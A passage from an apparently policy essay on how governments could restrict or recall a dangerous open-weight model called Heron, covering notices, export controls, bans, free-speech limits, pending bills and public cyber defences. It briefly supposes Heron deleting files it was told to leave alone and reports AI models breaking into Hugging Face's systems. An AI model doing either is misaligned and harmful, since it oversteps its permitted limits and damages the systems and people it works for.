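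Deployers that build on Heron need a notice listing the affected versions, what to use instead and the deadline for switching. One precedent is the December 2021 order in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA required civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect systems with a serious flaw in Log4j, a software component used in many programs. The order legally bound only those agencies, and everyone else could ignore CISA's advice. A notice about Heron would also have to allow enough time, since some deployers, like DoorDash, might need months to replace an embedded model.

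Governments can act faster as buyers. In February 2025 Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government devices under its protective security rules. The order did not apply to companies or private citizens, and it did not affect the published weights. A procurement ban also works only if officials know which model a product uses, and they may not, as with the Qwen search tool on the Federal Register's website.

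### Courts and the police

Liability puts pressure on companies that a regulator hasn't contacted. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, expects it to make deployers of modified models liable for the harm they cause. A company that kept Heron in its product after a public warning would have a weak defence. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who published a dangerous derivative would probably owe the victims nothing.

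Lawsuits are slow and their results are uncertain. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of what remained of Getty's case, and even a complete victory could not have removed the copies other people already had.

Prosecutors can charge people who use a model to commit crimes, but this leaves the model in circulation. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man under federal obscenity law with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. Investigators found him after Instagram reported that he had sent such images to a boy. They didn't need a record of who had downloaded the model, but the report came too late to prevent the crime. Someone who makes such images and never sends them to anyone leaves far fewer clues.

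### What export controls can still reach

US export controls are poorly suited to open weights because they generally don't cover information that is already public. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on model weights excluded open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

The department went further with hosted models in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order's legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the export rules "a strained fit" and found that sanctions law and powers over technology supply chains offered no firmer basis.

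In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) thinks the controls were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. He also reports that the government lifted them after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, so officials did gain something from the controls. With Heron, officials would have no one in Anthropic's position to bargain with.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Inference and cloud providers are the obvious candidates. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Commerce Department's jurisdiction could extend to a wide range of cloud services if the department is right that it can regulate remote access. The department could then forbid American providers to serve Heron to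 foreign customers. It would still need another law to protect Americans from misuse of the model by other Americans.

Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have been far less effective than controls on physical goods. An article in Just Security adds that such controls would require developers of open models to check their users' identities, which would end open access, and that they do little about domestic misuse.

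### Would a ban work?

A ban would combine several of these remedies by making it unlawful to distribute or run a particular model. MacCarthy supports such a ban for models that fail a safety assessment. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop only law-abiding American users while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway.

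MacCarthy compares this with the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people break those laws. He says people who wanted a forbidden model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban can reach. Driving the model underground would make it as unattractive to ordinary companies as a stolen credit card.

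MacCarthy is surely right about ordinary companies. Airbnb, for example, wouldn't run an illegal model to answer guests' questions. But he overstates how hard it would be for everyone else to use one, since they may already have a copy, use a platform abroad or own a suitable computer. The image archive also shows that "underground" can mean an ordinary website with a search box. Those models had broken platforms' rules rather than a law, though, and a law with penalties might deter more people.

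Gomes thinks restrictions can make matters worse by moving use out of sight. He expects people who lose legal access and have no supervised alternative to turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where oversight is minimal. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under eight months, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff used forbidden public AI tools. These examples are decent evidence that people evade restrictions, but weaker evidence that restrictions fail. The survey doesn't measure how many staff obeyed the rules, and neither example concerns banned weights.

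Gomes would rather govern the hardware. Future chips could prove what kind of work they were doing, and chips without such proof could face limits on large workloads. He acknowledges serious difficulties with older hardware and civil liberties. This would come much too late for Heron, since the chips that run it already exist and will work for years. His other suggestion, supervised cloud access at a subsidised price, is more useful here. A regulator could ban Heron generally and still let vetted security companies use it through a provider that keeps records.

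A rough calculation helps to explain why the two sides disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of Heron's use runs through companies the regulator can reach, and companies responsible for 80 per cent of that use comply:

0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56

So 56 per cent of use stops and 44 per cent remains. Of the remainder, 30 points were out of reach from the start and 14 run through companies that ignore the order. Now suppose Heron has 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 are criminals:

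| | Criminals use the same channels as everyone else | 90% of criminals are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals stopped | 560 | 80 |
| Lawful users stopped | 55,440 | 55,920 |
| Lawful users stopped for each criminal | 99 | 699 |

If most of the criminals run Heron on their own machines, the ban stops 56 per cent of all use but only 8 per cent of the use that worried the regulator, and the critics are mostly right. They would be wrong if the danger came from ordinary use, for instance if Heron sometimes deleted files it had been told to leave alone. That harm falls roughly in line with use, so the ban would prevent about 56 per cent of it.

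There is little data on where harmful use of real models takes place. Some of it appears to run through reachable companies, given the 3,930 image models at the two inference providers, but those providers don't publish usage figures for each model. Criminals can also switch to their own machines. If a quarter of the 560 in the first column did so, the ban would stop 420.

Lawful users may lose less than it seems, because most of them could switch to another model. Making even 699 people change their software could be justified to stop one attack on a hospital, but would not be to stop one person from cheating in a video game.

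A ban based on a model's nationality would disrupt far more users, because Chinese models make up such a large share of downloads. In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering banning companies from using Chinese open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that he doesn't consider such bans useful. His greatest worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States, and whether American businesses use Chinese models doesn't affect that risk. Such a ban could also hurt defenders. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that after American models broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, investigators used a Chinese model to find out what had happened.

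### Free speech and foreign territory

An American ban would also have to survive in court. The First Amendment protects the publication of ideas, and lawyers disagree about whether that protection covers model weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) says that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for machines. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models are a form of "pure speech". On that view, a ban would have to serve a compelling government interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

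Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but that restricting open release would still be a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. American courts rarely allow such orders. The government faced this problem in the 1990s, when it required a licence to export encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

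*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to settle the question. This seems wise. In a 1965 case, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, prove their case and submit to prompt review by a judge. A regulator could meet those conditions for Heron, because it has test results for that specific model, but would struggle to meet them for a whole class of models it had never tested.

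These limits apply to the government, not to Hugging Face, which can remove Heron at any time under its own rules. Officials may ask for its removal, but they can't use threats to suppress protected speech.

Borders are a harder limit, because an American or European order has little force at a Chinese platform such as ModelScope. MacCarthy considers this the real enforcement problem and hopes for cooperation with China, since the United States and China already work together against child abuse networks and scam centres. If Webster is right that a cyber threat to China's interests could persuade Beijing to act, the regulator's best argument would be to show that Heron can break into software that Chinese companies also use.

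A ban can also affect countries that had no say in it. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. If a ministry elsewhere lost the small open model it runs on its own servers, it might have to send its citizens' data abroad.

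### What Congress is considering

The most relevant American proposal would let the government block certain models before release if it judged them unsafe. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill in September 2026, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a blocking order in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not yet published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

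A power to block release would have helped with Heron only if the regulator had recognised the danger in month 0. The bill would apply to the most advanced models, so it might also miss an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier. The current US testing framework does not cover open-weight models.

Another bill, which Congress advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). That might change which models people choose next, but the bill contains no obvious remedy for a dangerous one already in use. Both bills will lapse if they haven't passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

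The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October, proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law for the leading AI companies, which want one so that they can cooperate on security threats. In return, the companies would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed an independent risk evaluation.

This would make it easier to act against Heron, because deployers obey a notice more readily when they have a tested replacement. But a schedule could also put pressure on evaluators. If a company had promised a release in March and the tests were unfinished, the evaluators would be tempted to pass the model, and nobody could recall it after its release. The law should state that a company keeps its safe harbour when a failed or unfinished evaluation delays a release.

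### Defending against copies nobody can find

Public defences are the only remedy that works against copies the regulator will never find. Özcan and colleagues argue for this kind of preparation alongside technical safeguards. Computer security has dealt with the same problem. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw for which the US National Security Agency had written an attack tool. The tool appeared online in April, and no one could recall it. Computers with the fix were protected, but in May the WannaCry attack spread through those without it and disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England.

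For Heron, the regulator could give software makers the full test results and computing time to run the model on their own code. They could then fix the flaws that Heron is good at finding, and hospitals and electricity companies could install those fixes first. This defensive use also gives defenders a reason to keep access to capable open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues for preserving a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

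Suppose the ban stops only 80 of the 1,000 criminals, and the fixes make half of the remaining attacks fail. If each criminal would have carried out the same number of successful attacks, the total falls to:

0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46

Successful attacks fall by 54 per cent, almost entirely because of the software fixes. These take time to write and install, though, and some hospital equipment is too old to update. Public defences also vary widely by type of harm. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA can make a dangerous biology model less useful to an attacker, but no software update protects someone whose photograph a stranger has turned into a fake nude image. For models that make such images, the regulator has to rely on platforms, inference providers and the police, even though some copies of the models will survive.
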